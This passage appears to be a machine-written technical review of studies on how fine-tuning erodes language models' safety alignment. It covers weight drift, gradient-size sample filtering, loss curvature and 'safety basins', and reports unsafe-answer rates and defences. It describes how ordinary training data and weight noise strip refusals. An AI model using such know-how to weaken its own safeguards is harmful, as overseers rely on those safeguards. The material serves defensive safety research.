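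How far the weights move cannot fully explain the loss of safety. Penalizing the size of the weight change hardly helped, since 14.4% of answers were still unsafe after training on Dolly and safety did not improve on Alpaca, though a stronger penalty might have done more. The data also mattered. Training on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another set of ordinary instructions, led to no unsafe answers, compared with 16.0% after training on a similar number from Dolly.

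Kim and colleagues recommend another remedy, which averages the weights during training to keep the model near its starting point. It reduced unsafe answers to 2.7% on Dolly, but it's unclear from the published formula why. In the version with the best results, each update keeps a quarter of the running average and takes three quarters from the current weights, so after ten updates the original weights make up less than a millionth of the average.

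Training settings also matter when interpreting the results of Guo and colleagues. They trained all weights with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, which had caused high rates of unsafe answers in the experiments by Kim and colleagues. In the variant with 256 safety examples, training on 100 harmless examples lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 66 to 52, which suggests that the updates were damaging the model generally. After LoRA training on the same number of examples, the score was 68 and 24.5% of answers were unsafe, compared with 85.7% when all weights were trained. The released model gave fewer unsafe answers after LoRA training than before (2.4% compared with 6.2%). After 5,000 examples, however, LoRA's rates had risen to 58.8% for the variant and 44.8% for the released model.

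In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) propose gradient size as the predictor of safety loss. They measured the size of each Dolly example's gradient before training, then trained each model on 3,000 examples that had large gradients, had gradients near the median, or were chosen at random. The table gives the share of unsafe answers on AdvBench.

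| Model | Before training | Medium gradients | Random | Large gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.1% | 5.8% | 12.7% | 18.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 4.9% | 9.8% | 15.1% |

They turned this into a defence that filters out large-gradient examples during training. Over a sequence of four tasks, it lowered the average rate of unsafe answers from 36.7% to 10.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 44.2% to 18.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. Training on the examples with the smallest gradients was safer still, but the models learned the tasks slightly less well.

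Gradient size and conflict are compatible explanations for the damage. By the first-order rule, quadrupling either the gradient's length or the learning rate quadruples the damage at a given angle. A fair comparison would need the inner product of the examples' gradients with a gradient for refusals, which neither Bach and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues report.

Examples with large gradients also had shorter answers, averaging 11.5 tokens compared with 55 for medium gradients and 202 for small ones, and many were classification questions. Answer length might therefore explain the results as well as gradient size does.

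Bach and colleagues argue that gradient size alone is not the problem, because limiting the length of gradients during training only reduced unsafe answers from 36.7% to 31.2%. But they trained with AdamW, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so shortening all the gradients has little effect on the updates. Limiting gradient length had a larger effect in the experiments by Kim and colleagues, where it reduced unsafe answers from 16.0% to 9.6%.

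They also compared the direction of each example's gradient with the difference between the model's weights before and after its instruction and safety training. Over the whole network, the cosine between the two was only about 0.006. Among the weights that had changed most in parts of Qwen's final layer, it was 0.119 for large gradients and 0.104 for medium ones. The middle layers showed no effect. This supports the suspicion that a cosine over all weights hides what happens in the last layers.

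Bach and colleagues interpret a positive cosine as a pull back toward the pretrained weights, which is puzzling because their definitions imply movement away from them. They compare the direction toward those weights with the gradient of the loss, and training steps go against that gradient. Their evidence from the models' outputs is easier to interpret. After training on large-gradient examples, the outputs were closer to the pretrained model's and further from the safety-trained model's than after training on medium-gradient ones.

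### Sharp or flat curvature

The theory of Springer and colleagues depends on sharp curvature, because the damage it predicts grows with F. But Guo and colleagues report that safety training flattened the curvature, reducing the largest eigenvalues by a factor of about 100 in most layers. If so, a given move away from the safe model should do about a hundredth of the damage it would have done with the old curvature.

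Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Springer and colleagues show that curvature is concentrated in a few directions, but they don't compare the amount of curvature before and after safety training. Guo and colleagues find the same concentration, and also much less curvature after safety training. Some of that reduction is automatic, because they measured it on examples from the safety training set. A model that has learned to predict these refusals almost perfectly has small gradients on them, and even smaller squared gradients.

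In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026) take a third position, finding that curvature hardly changes. They mapped the loss of a Llama-3 model on a grid of small weight changes before and after fine-tuning. By their measure, the pattern of curvature changed by 1.46% for harmful content and by 20.37% for ordinary instructions. The measure is one minus the absolute correlation between the two maps, so it ignores scale. If fine-tuning made every point on the map 11 times as curved, the reported change would be zero, so the result doesn't contradict the 11.2-fold rise that Guo and colleagues found.

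The loss of safety also depends on the direction and distance the weights move. In the *AsFT* tests by Yang and colleagues, a model could move farther in some directions than in others before it became unsafe. Kim and colleagues plotted a narrow, steep loss surface for harmful prompts and a wide, smooth one for harmless prompts. When they added random noise to the weights, refusals disappeared at a noise level that only slightly reduced the model's other abilities. Bach and colleagues adopt the idea of a "safety basin" from earlier work. Safety is almost constant inside this region around the original weights and collapses suddenly at its edge.

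The flat basin with a sharp edge appears in the share of unsafe answers, which can jump while the underlying probabilities change smoothly. Suppose a model always begins its answer with the more probable of two openings, a refusal or an agreement. As the probability of refusing falls from 0.99 to 0.51, the share of unsafe answers stays at zero, and at 0.49 it reaches 100%. But the loss on refusals climbs steadily from 0.01 to 0.67 during the fall to 0.51, so g_cost, if computed from this loss, can show the drift well before the first unsafe answer.
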